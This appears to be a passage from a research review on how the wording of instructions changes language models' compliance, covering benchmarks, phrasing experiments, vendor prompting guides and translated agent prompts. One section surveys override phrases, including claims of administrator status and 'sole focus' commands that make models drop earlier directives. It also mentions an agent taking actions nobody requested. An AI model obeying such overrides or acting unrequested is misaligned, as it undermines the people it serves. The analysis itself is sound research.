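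Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. These low scores may not be due to overfitting alone, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose the new rules partly for their difficulty. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained models on IFEval's own rules but varied the numbers in them. A model trained on numbers outside the test's range, such as 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20, consistently scored lower than one trained on numbers within it.

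Scores on IFBench have since risen, but unevenly. Ai2 (2026), which created the benchmark, reported in May that Grok 4.20 had reached 82.9% and GPT-5.5 75.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a general ability index. The top score had barely changed by November, when Grok 4.3 led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%. Other successors put more rules in each prompt. MOSAIC, for example, has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 rules each, according to *LIFT* (2026).

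A model can score higher on compliance while giving worse replies. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for satisfying checkable rules. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rates general replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Their example is a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Such a rule makes it hard to write a usable recipe, and models trained this way tended to prioritize the rule.

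Dong and colleagues tested whether success on IFEval carries over to similar prompts. They expanded each of the 541 prompts into a set of ten and counted a set as passed only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 66% of the sets (0.959¹⁰). Its failures therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, although the ten prompts in a set may not be equally difficult.

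This fall is only partly an effect of wording, because some of the related prompts change the limit, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or add a second rule. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many replies fail. The second limit is looser, so misinterpretation probably did not cause these failures. The model may be unreliable at controlling length.

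### Numbers, letters and Roman numerals

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested a much simpler rule. They told 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to "Pick the correct option" in a multiple-choice question and "Respond with only the letter". In two other versions, the options had numbers or Roman numerals, and the instruction changed to match. These are some of the accuracies on MMLU, in percent:

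| Model | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 models | 63.1 | 42.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.6 | 47.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.8 | 70.4 | 67.9 |
| Phi-3, 14 billion parameters | 63.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the low scores must come from replies that don't use a listed label, since random guessing would score 25% and some models scored 0%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, 98.8% of replies on average were valid labels when the options had numbers, compared with 51.2% for letters and 44.1% for Roman numerals. Many models answered with an ordinary number even when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted these numbers, the count of models with more than 80% acceptable replies rose from 7 to 13.

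A reply counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label. By this standard, "A. Bladder" is wrong when the answer is A. That reply breaks the instruction to give only the letter and could crash a program that expects one character, but a person could easily read it. The averages therefore count only right answers given in the required form.

Lim and Lim also removed the instruction and left only the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Across the 17 models they tested this way, average MMLU accuracy fell by 1.9 points with numbers, 5.7 with letters and 10.8 with Roman numerals. The fall for letters was not statistically significant, partly because the effect varied so much between models. Qwen2.5-7B lost 32.5 points, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 14.6.

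Exact-match scoring makes this result especially hard to interpret. Without the instruction, the prompt doesn't forbid "A. Bladder", yet that reply scores zero. Some of the loss may therefore come from models that answered reasonably. The same may be true of a version that kept the instruction but left the options blank, where accuracy with letters fell to 13.9%. Lim and Lim take this as evidence that the models cannot carry out a simple directive, but a model that pointed out the missing options, or answered "the bladder", would arguably be more helpful than one that picked a letter at random.

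Lim and Lim also compressed the models, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so that most would fit on a single graphics card. Rounding the parameters this way can change which token is most probable when the top two have similar probabilities. They did not run the uncompressed models, so it is unclear how much of the effect the compression caused. In the version published in 2026, they also name tokenization, the way a model splits text into tokens, as a possible cause.

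The published figures for MMLU-Pro are also inconsistent. One table gives the larger Phi-3 model an accuracy of 30.5% with letters, while another shows that it never wrote a valid letter. Under exact-match scoring, the two results cannot both be right. The gaps on MMLU are still large, but they come from particular compressed models, and all three versions of the instruction were commands.

Lim and Lim compared five of the models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but did not reliably make the models less dependent on the labels, since the gap between label styles narrowed in only five.

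### Different ways to ask for exactly eight words

An October 2026 audit kept the rule fixed and changed only its wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, wrote 100 short tasks with target lengths of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered each task three times with each wording. The main results leave out two Gemini models whose saved replies were too short to be informative. The table shows how often the other eleven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote exactly the right number of words:

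| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

The failures were often correct answers of the wrong length. When asked for five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." with the plain command, but with the last wording in the table it added "here", which made the answer six words long. Its overall compliance fell from 54.7% to 4.7% between those two wordings, while that of Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 82.3% to 79.0%.

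Opus is still sensitive to rewording. In a second experiment, its compliance dropped from 80.7% with the plain command to 24.0% with "Use no word count except N", and it fell from first to fifth among the eleven models. That wording also had the lowest average compliance, at 18.7%. When asked this way to give the chemical symbol for gold in five words, GPT-5.5 answered only "Au".

Negation alone does not explain the results, since "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain command. Zhan and colleagues also tried two positive alternatives on nine of the models:

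| Wording | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

They attribute the lower scores of the two alternatives to greater length and to the later position of the number. But both alternatives are also statements, whereas the original is a command. The gap of 7 to 18 points is some of the more suggestive evidence that commands improve adherence, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a command from the effects of length and position. Using a command is not enough by itself, because the "Avoid using" version is also a command and did worst.

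Of the twelve wordings that Zhan and colleagues tested, the four that contain the phrase "exactly N words" had compliance of about 47% or more, and the other eight had about 41% or less. Models may handle this common phrase better because they have seen it more often in training. The audit was not designed to test this, and a direct test would have to put the same phrase into commands, questions and statements of similar length.

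Human readers mostly understood even the wordings that models handled badly. Five annotators judged six of the wordings, and for each one, at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", which lowered the models' compliance by 12 points. However, the annotators only judged what the instructions meant and did not write answers, so the comparison does not show that people would follow these wordings more consistently than models.

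The effect was smaller for an easier rule. Six models wrote between 8 and 12 words 89.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 85.8% with a direct prohibition and 80.6% with an instruction to avoid other lengths. The effect was larger when they had to use a given keyword exactly once, with compliance rates of 77.4%, 55.3% and 44.3% respectively. The most common failure was leaving the keyword out. Models may respond to "avoid" and the keyword without taking in the rest of the instruction, and so omit the word. A similar reversal occurred in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments, where the steering vector for a forbidden word made that word more likely.

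For JSON replies, the "avoid" wording had the highest average compliance (20.6%, against 13.1% with the positive wording). Almost all of this gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%. DeepSeek Chat fell from 71% to 62%, and both Claude models scored zero with every wording, possibly because they placed the JSON inside a formatted code block, which the strict check would reject. This result shows that the best wording can depend on the model and the rule, but it is poor evidence that "avoid" helps with JSON in general.

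Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. A model that can draft a sentence, count the words and correct it before replying might depend much less on how the limit is worded.

### Instructions to give a different answer

Rules about format leave the answer unchanged. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested whether models would change the answer when told to. In July 2026 they gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 ordinary instructions and conflicting ones, such as to choose an incorrect option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the answer to a sum. Only the opening line of the prompt changed. For film reviews, the ordinary prompt began "Classify the sentiment of the following text correctly", and the conflicting one asked the model to classify the text and "then return the opposite sentiment".

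They first found the questions that a model answered correctly with the ordinary instruction, then measured how often it still gave the same answer when told not to:

failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the ordinary one

Here "correctly" always refers to the original answer, so a correct reply to the conflicting instruction is a failure to follow it. If a model gets 80 of 100 reviews right and repeats the true label for 60 of those 80 when asked for the opposite, its failure rate is 75%. The table gives averages over three versions of each instruction:

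| Model size | Science questions, accuracy | Science questions, failure rate | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 billion | 80.3% | 92.1% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 billion | 91.7% | 36.1% | 89.1% | 36.8% |
| 9 billion | 94.5% | 20.1% | 90.4% | 49.9% |
| 27 billion | 97.5% | 0.5% | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The smallest model could classify most film reviews but almost never reversed its answer, while the largest usually did. The 9-billion-parameter model did no better than chance at reversing film labels, since a model that chose labels at random would also fail about 50% of the time.

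For science questions and reviews, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the probabilities of the allowed answers. This ruled out format errors, so the failures must have been in the choice of answer. The models also had to answer immediately, with their reasoning mode switched off, which may have made the conflicting instructions harder to follow, as in Li and colleagues' test of reversed labels.

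The choice among the three conflicting instructions sometimes had a large effect on compliance. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. With only three wordings, those figures imply a failure rate below 7% for one wording and above 84% for another. All three wordings were explicit commands to give the opposite label, so such a command did not guarantee compliance. The wordings differed in length and in how they broke the task into steps, and either difference could explain the gap.

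### Right labels in broken JSON

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured both knowledge and compliance in the same replies. They asked eight open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each reply had to be a JSON object with the category, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases from the text. They ran one base prompt and three paraphrases of it three times each.

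The table shows how often a program could extract valid JSON from the replies of four of the models. The last column shows how often a paraphrase led to the same category as the base prompt, using a lenient method that could find the category even in broken JSON:

| Model | Base prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 91–93% |
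| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% | 94–95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% | 83–94% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 28.9% | 88.6% | 14.1% | 20–35% |

Qwen's judgments hardly changed, but with two of the paraphrases, a program could not use most of its replies. With the base prompt, Qwen produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the items, so random variation cannot explain these failures.

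The four prompts that Maiti and Chowdhury describe as having identical requirements differ in a detail that may explain Qwen's failures. The base prompt and paraphrase 2 say that the key phrases must be "a list", while paraphrases 1 and 3 say only that the field must contain three phrases. In the one failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, Qwen wrote the three phrases without the square brackets that JSON requires for a list. Leaving out the word "list" may therefore have mattered more than the rephrasing. The omission cannot explain Llama's results, because Llama failed with paraphrase 2, which has the word, and did well with paraphrase 3, which does not.

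Paraphrase 3 also contains an infinitive directive, "Your task is to classify the article", while the base prompt uses the command "Classify the text". Llama did slightly better with paraphrase 3 than with the base prompt, and Qwen did far worse. Qwen did just as badly with paraphrase 1, which uses commands, so the infinitive probably didn't cause its poor result.

The best combination of model and prompt met all the requirements in only 58% of replies. Every prompt prohibited text outside the JSON, yet no combination produced JSON alone more than about 15% of the time. Replies were limited to 150 tokens, so some may have been invalid only because a long introduction left too little room to complete the JSON object.

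### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose someone wants a program to sort thousands of film reviews and starts with the vague question "What do you make of this review?" A more explicit version would be:

"Classify this review as positive or negative. If it gives no opinion, use the label unclear. Answer using exactly one word."

Each added phrase makes some failures less likely but leaves others possible:

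| Added phrase | Failure it can prevent | Failure it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Classify this review | A summary or a discussion of the film | A label of the model's own, such as "two stars" |
| as positive or negative | Labels that the program does not expect | A forced guess when the review has no opinion |
| If it gives no opinion, use the label unclear | That forced guess | Too many reviews labelled "unclear" |
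| Answer using exactly one word | An explanation around the label | A wrong label, or a full stop after the right one |

The program can then check whether the reply is "positive", "negative" or "unclear". Four possible replies to "I walked out after an hour" show what this check can catch:

- "negative" is valid and correct.
- "This review is negative" is correct but fails the check.
- "Negative." fails only if the program is strict about capitals and punctuation. It is easier to make the program ignore these than to add another rule to the prompt.
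- "unclear" passes but is probably wrong. The reviewer never says that the film is bad, so the phrase meant to prevent guesses could cause this mistake.

Finding replies that use a valid label but the wrong one requires a sample of reviews that people have labelled. Someone comparing two phrasings should report both the share of valid replies and the accuracy among them, because invalid and inaccurate replies need different remedies. Software can guarantee a valid reply under any wording by restricting the model to the three labels, but it cannot ensure that the chosen label is correct.

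## How literally and how strongly commands are taken

Requests to a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run programs, are often more ambiguous than a request for a one-word label. Someone who asks "Can you suggest some changes?" may want a list of ideas or may expect the agent to edit the code. The companies that develop the leading models publish advice on such requests and on how forceful instructions should be. They rarely publish the tests behind this advice, so it is good evidence of problems they have seen in their own models, but not of how common those problems are.

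### Questions that ask for action

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude sometimes answers "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" with suggestions alone, even if the user wanted the changes made. Anthropic recommends "Change this function to improve its performance" instead. The two prompts name different actions, and the advice is mostly about naming the action, not about choosing commands over questions. "Suggest some changes" is a command and would presumably have the same problem, while "Can you change this function?" probably would not. ChatGPT users named the action less often in 2025 than in 2023. Anthropic gave the same example in October 2025 for the models of that time, so either the behavior has lasted through several generations or Anthropic has not updated the page.

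OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* addresses sentence form more directly, with a sample instruction developers can use to have the model treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work, rather than stopping after it confirms that it can. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification when the user's intent is unclear.

The sample text in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* pushes the other way. If the user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, the model should report its assessment and wait for a request before fixing anything. Anthropic offers this because Fable 5 occasionally takes actions that nobody requested, such as drafting an email. The same message could therefore lead to different behavior under the two samples:

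| User's message | Likely result with OpenAI's sample | Likely result with Anthropic's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the login bug. | A fix | A fix |
| Can you fix the login bug? | A fix | Probably a fix |
| I want the login page to stop crashing. | A fix | Unclear |
| The login page keeps crashing. | Unclear | A diagnosis only |

An experiment that compares commands with indirect requests in a finished product partly measures which of these policies the developer chose. To learn how the model itself treats indirect requests, a researcher would have to remove such text from the system prompt or keep it the same for every model.

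A command can also leave most of the task unstated. In a benchmark from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, one task consists of an error report and the single word "fix". The word is a plain imperative, but nearly everything the model needs to know comes from the error report. The model has to work out what the user wants, find the cause of the error and check its own repair. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives Fable 5's score on the whole benchmark as 72.9%, with no separate result for this task.

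### Instructions applied only where they are stated

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the model as reading prompts literally, especially when developers set it to spend little effort on a task. It does not extend an instruction from one item to another, so a user who wants a format throughout a document should write "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". OpenAI similarly describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly.

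Anthropic illustrates the drawback with code review. Developers often tell a reviewing model to "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 may find as many bugs as before but leave out those it considers minor, which lowers its measured recall, the share of real bugs that appear in its report. Suppose a program has 20 bugs and the model finds 16, of which 6 are serious. Its recall is 80% if it reports all 16, but 30% if it follows the instruction and reports only the serious ones. Anthropic recommends asking for every finding with an estimate of its severity, then filtering the list in a separate step.

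This is responsiveness rather than wording sensitivity, because asking for serious bugs is a different request from asking for all bugs. It can still look like a fault to a developer who changes models and keeps the prompt, because the earlier model may have partly ignored the restriction and the developer may have come to depend on that.

### Emphatic words

Developers have often used capitals and words such as "must" to make models obey. Anthropic now advises softening this language for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Earlier models used their tools too rarely, so developers wrote lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt and may overuse the tool if the line stays in. Anthropic suggests the plainer command "Use this tool when..." instead.

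Suppose 50 of 100 questions require a web search. With the plain command, an agent searches on 45 of those 50 and on 3 of the others. With the emphatic version, it searches on 49 of the 50 but also on 20 of the others. Emphasis reduces missed searches from 5 to 1 but increases unnecessary ones from 3 to 20. A test that included only questions requiring a search would show the improvement but would not reveal the increase in unnecessary searches.

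OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgment calls, such as when to search again, it recommends stating the conditions for each choice. This is a change from OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.1, which included the sample line "You MUST plan extensively before each function call", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*.

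Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Where the old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default and never to write long ones, the new prompt has the more general instruction "Write code that reads like the surrounding code".

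That replacement is also an imperative, so the result is not evidence against commands. It also doesn't isolate the effect of emphasis, because Anthropic changed the length, the content and the number of rules at the same time. Anthropic's finding about conflicting instructions may be more useful. In its own staff's sessions, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", from different parts of the prompt. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to reason about the contradiction first. An absolute rule is more likely to cause such conflicts because it makes no exception for cases where another instruction applies.

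### Prohibitions and reasons

Anthropic advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what to avoid. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". (Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text.) The second version is phrased positively, but it also gives more information. A reply of one-line fragments without markdown would satisfy the first version, though it is probably not what the developer wanted.

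Prohibitions can fail for the same reason in design work. Opus 4.8 tends to give websites a cream background, and Anthropic reports that "don't use cream" usually moves it to another fixed set of colors instead of producing variety. The model obeys the instruction, but the instruction excludes only one option, and the model chooses among the rest by habit. Listing specific colors works reliably.

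Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns against overly broad prohibitions, such as "What was the profit? Do not infer." If a document gives revenue of $500 and costs of $400, a model that takes this literally may refuse to subtract to find the profit. Google suggests a narrower prohibition, which tells the model to calculate and deduce from the text but not to bring in outside information. Google adds that in complex requests the model may drop prohibitions and word limits that come too early, and recommends putting them at the end. The advice is for Gemini 3, and Google has since released Gemini 4 models.

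The companies do not always follow the positive-wording rule themselves. One of Anthropic's sample prompts, on the same page as the advice, includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". In Zhan and colleagues' word-count tests, a double negative did as well as the plain command, which also suggests that the rule is too simple. How clearly an instruction describes an acceptable reply may matter more than whether it contains "not".

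Anthropic also recommends giving reasons for instructions. It rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than an instruction explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The explanation should help the model generalize, for example by also avoiding tables and emoji. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests first stating the larger task, who it is for and what they need, and then making the request.

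Giving a reason for a rule can help by supplying information or by making the rule seem more important. A researcher could compare a rule against ellipses on its own, the rule with the real reason, and the rule with an equally long but useless reason, such as that the prompt writer dislikes ellipses. If both reasons reduced ellipses equally, the rule's apparent importance would be the more likely cause. If only the real reason also reduced tables and emoji, the model must have used the information in it.

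### Two conflicting requests

When a model already obeys an instruction nearly every time, more forceful wording can hardly raise compliance. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* by giving models two conflicting directives. In one pair, the first directive asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves team productivity, and the second asks for a paragraph arguing that it reduces productivity, each without opposing views. In another pair, one directive asks for a summary only in bullet points, and the other asks for the same summary with no bullet points.

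The researchers put a phrase of 3 to 19 words before the second directive, such as "Make this the sole focus right now:". Another language model judged whether the reply satisfied only the first directive, only the second, both or neither. Its judgments matched the researchers' on all 200 replies they checked. They used 400 phrases and 50 pairs of directives, with each pair in both orders so that a preference for one side of an argument would not distort the results.

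Without an added phrase, the five models attempted both directives in 75% to 97% of cases. With one, they often followed only the second:

| Model | Replies that followed only the second directive |
|---|---|
| Two Qwen3 models | 64% and 60% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 27% |

Part of this effect comes from inserting any text at all, whatever it means. As a control, Geng and colleagues inserted nonsense text (*lorem ipsum*) of similar length. The Qwen models then followed only the second directive in 42.1% of cases, sometimes using the nonsense as a heading. Without added text, one of these models, Qwen3-Next-80B, had attempted both directives 97% of the time, so it followed only the second at most 3% of the time. For that model, the nonsense text alone produced about two thirds of the total shift.

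In every model, replies that followed only the second directive were still 43% to 233% more common with meaningful phrases than with nonsense. These increases are relative, so a 43% rise from 42.1% gives about 60%, an increase of 18 percentage points.

Geng and colleagues sorted the phrases into 13 strategies. The models largely agreed on which strategies worked best, with a concordance of 0.84 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. These are examples from the top three and bottom two:

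| Strategy | Example | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with: | Top three |
| Claim of status | As your system administrator [...] Complete this task: | Top three |
| Direct override | Make this the sole focus right now: | Top three |
| Social proof | Most AI assistants [...] Can you help me with: | Bottom two |
| Hypothetical | In a theoretical framework, how would you approach: | Bottom two |

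The ten most effective phrases led models to follow only the second directive 74% to 85% of the time, while the ten least effective did so less than 11% of the time.

Geng and colleagues describe the phrases as changing how a directive comes across but not the task itself, which is doubtful for the direct overrides. "Make this the sole focus" is an instruction to disregard the other directive, so a model that does so is following an instruction about priority. The claim of status also includes an announcement that settings have changed, which suggests that the new task replaces the old one. "How would you approach" changes the task in the opposite direction, because the user is asking for a plan instead of the finished text.

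The examples also differ in grammatical mood. The three from the top strategies end in commands, and the two from the bottom strategies are questions. Mood could therefore explain part of the ranking, which would then be some of the stronger evidence that commands increase adherence. But each example is only one of about 30 phrases in its strategy, and those phrases varied a lot. Geng and colleagues have published all 400 phrases, so someone could compare commands with questions within each strategy.

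The size of the effects also depends on the design. In a pilot, phrases before the first directive made much less difference, and models attempted both directives more than 60% of the time, so the researchers put phrases only before the second. Both directives were also in a single user message, so the results do not show that a user who claims to be an administrator can override a real system prompt. However, the researchers cite their earlier work, in which models often failed to prioritize system prompts over conflicting user messages. Models may also obey commands in documents they were only meant to read.

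### A coding agent's rules in four languages

All these phrases were in English, and a command may not have the same force in another language. In *Imperative Interference*, Tony Mason took an earlier version of Claude Code's system prompt, divided it into 56 blocks, and had Gemini Flash 2.0 translate it into Mandarin, French and Spanish. Mason could remove 22 of the blocks without breaking the agent's tools or security rules, and wrote one test message for each. The messages stayed in English. Four models answered each message three times, and received a score from 0 to 1 for following the relevant rule:

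| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

No language was best for every model, and scores on single rules varied far more than these averages. Some of this variation had little to do with commands. Haiku's score for delegating work to a tool called Explore fell from 1.00 in English to 0.22 in Spanish. The translation turned the name into the ordinary verb "explorar", which probably hid the fact that it was a tool. On another rule, Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00 in Mandarin, where the translator had put the word for "prefer" in bold. This accidental change is weak evidence that emphasis can help, since it comes from one rule and one model.

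Mason then rewrote one block, which restricts what the agent may do while it saves changes to a project. The original described a procedure with conditions. The new version was a list of facts, including "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". For each model, Mason calculated the variance of the scores across the four languages:

variance = average of (score in a language − mean score)²

A model that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of about 0.19, while equal scores give a variance of 0. The average variance across the four models fell by 81%, from 0.1567 to 0.0290. Haiku accounted for most of the change. Its score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00, and its variance fell to 0.

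To test whether this could be chance, Mason compared the change with those for the other 21 rules, whose wording had stayed the same. None had fallen as much. If the rewritten rule were no different from the others, the probability that it would have the largest fall of the 22 is

p = 1 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.045

This is the lowest p-value the test can give. If a single unchanged rule had fallen further, p would have been 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09. The rewritten block also had an unusually high variance to begin with, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again.

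A model that breaks the rule in every language has a variance of 0, so a lower variance is not always an improvement. This may have happened with Gemini, but the published results conflict. In one place Gemini scores 1.00 in Mandarin with the original block, and in another it scores 0.00 in every language with every version. The second account seems wrong, because if Gemini's variance had been 0 throughout, leaving it out would not have changed the 81% reduction to 77%. Part of the fall in variance may therefore come from Gemini getting worse in Mandarin.

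### Rules that interfere with each other

Mason also removed blocks to find out how they affected one another. If a model's average score falls when a block is missing, the block was helping overall, and if the score rises, it was interfering. With Haiku, removing any block lowered the average in English, but removing most of them raised it in Spanish. For example, removing the ban on time estimates changed the average by −0.140 in English and +0.078 in Spanish.

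Mason next rewrote three of about eleven commands in the Spanish prompt as statements and removed blocks in pairs. The average effect of a removal moved from +0.010 to −0.055, and the number of rules with apparent interference fell from 7 to 4 out of 22. Three rules that Mason had not rewritten also moved from interference to cooperation. Mason concludes that commands carry a different social force in Spanish and that a prompt with many of them sounds like several competing authorities.

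That explanation goes well beyond the data. The starting value of +0.010 is close to zero, and Mason did not test whether the difference between English and Spanish was statistically significant. Mason also compared every removal with the same complete prompt. If the complete English prompt happened to score unusually high in its three trials, every block would look more helpful than it was.

The results for rules that Mason left alone may have changed simply because three other blocks of the prompt changed, whether or not those blocks were commands. In a separate test, Mason added neutral filler to the Mandarin prompt, and Haiku's score for delegating work to Explore fell from 1.0 to 0.28.

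The rewrites changed more than grammatical mood. One replaced "Debes usar proactivamente" ("You must use proactively") with a label that lists the tool as available, which drops the request to use it. "Debes usar" is also grammatically a statement, though Mason counts it as imperative. Another rewrite replaced "MUY frecuentemente" ("VERY frequently") with "muy alta" ("very high"), which removed both the capitals and the command.

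Mason also reports that "procedural" rules varied 2.9 times as much across languages as "declarative" ones. But the declarative group includes plain commands of the form "Do X" and "Don't do X", while the procedural group has the form "When X, do Y not Z". The result therefore suggests that conditions translate poorly, but it does not compare commands with statements.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. The tested model judged its own replies for some of the 22 rules, but Mason gives the number as 7 when describing the method and 18 when discussing costs. The removal experiments used only Haiku, and no native speaker checked the translations.

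### Whether commands or descriptions transfer better

Mason recommends descriptions such as "X: disabled" for prompts that have to work in several languages. The evidence is one block tested on four models and three blocks tested on one. There is little evidence that descriptions work better than commands in English. Jang and colleagues found almost no average difference between commands and statements on mathematics problems, and Zhan and colleagues found that the plain command for an exact word count worked better than two statements. Any advantage of descriptions may be limited to translated prompts or long prompts with many rules.

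A fair test would separate the mood of a rule from its layout:

| | Sentence | Labeled item |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Do not use TodoWrite during commits. | During commits: do not use TodoWrite. |
| Statement | TodoWrite is off limits during commits. | During commits: TodoWrite off limits. |

Mood would be the likely cause if both versions in the bottom row transferred better than those above them, and layout would be if both versions in the right-hand column transferred better than those to their left. Layout seems at least as plausible, since Mason's most successful rewrite turned a conditional procedure into a flat list.

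The table describes a forbidden tool as "off limits" because "disabled" would mean that the tool does not work, which may be false. If the tool still appears among those the agent can call, "disabled" makes the prompt contradictory. If a user later asks for the tool, the agent might also wrongly reply that it is unavailable instead of explaining that a rule forbids it.

The test would need many rules, because any single rule may have its own translation problem, as Explore did. If improvement and decline are equally likely, the probability that ten rewritten rules would all improve by chance is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Native speakers should write each version, and the tested model should not score its own replies. The researchers should report average adherence as well as variance, so that consistent failure does not count as success. They should also include users who write in the same non-English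 language as the system prompt, which Mason did not test.

Spanish would allow a further comparison because, like French, it can use an infinitive as a command. The notice "No fumar" ("No smoking"), for example, uses neither the familiar nor the formal form of address. If social force causes the interference, infinitives should reduce it while keeping the same verb and request. If infinitives caused as much interference as ordinary commands but labels still caused less, Mason's explanation would be less likely. Mason's project cost $68.95 in model fees, so a larger replication would be affordable.

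## Training methods that reduce dependence on wording

Prompt writers can work around a model's sensitivity to wording, but developers can also try to train it away. The ideal model would treat "Classify this review" and "Can you classify this review?" as the same request, but "Suggest some changes to this function" and "Change this function" as different ones. For two phrasings A and B of one task, the goal is

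p(response | A) ≈ p(response | B)

A model trained to depend less on wording must still change its response when the task changes. The usual instruction-tuning loss never compares two phrasings of the same instruction, so researchers have tried changing the training data or the loss.

### Several templates for each task

In multi-template tuning, developers turn each training example into several prompts with different templates and keep the usual loss. FLAN and T0 both used this method. Developers also have to decide which prompts go into the same batch, the group of examples whose gradients the training program averages before it updates the model. With two reviews, two templates (a command and a question) and two prompts per batch, the options are:

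| Scheme | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single template | Both reviews with the command | None |
| All templates in one batch | Review 1 with the command and the question | Review 2 with the command and the question |
| One template per batch | Both reviews with the command | Both reviews with the question |
| Shuffled | Any two of the four prompts | The other two |

In experiments with two small models, Sadrieh found that extra templates generally raised both the average score and the score with the worst template, though each addition helped less than the one before. Picking one very good template did not replace using several, and the best template for one model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of the datasets.

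### Penalizing different predictions

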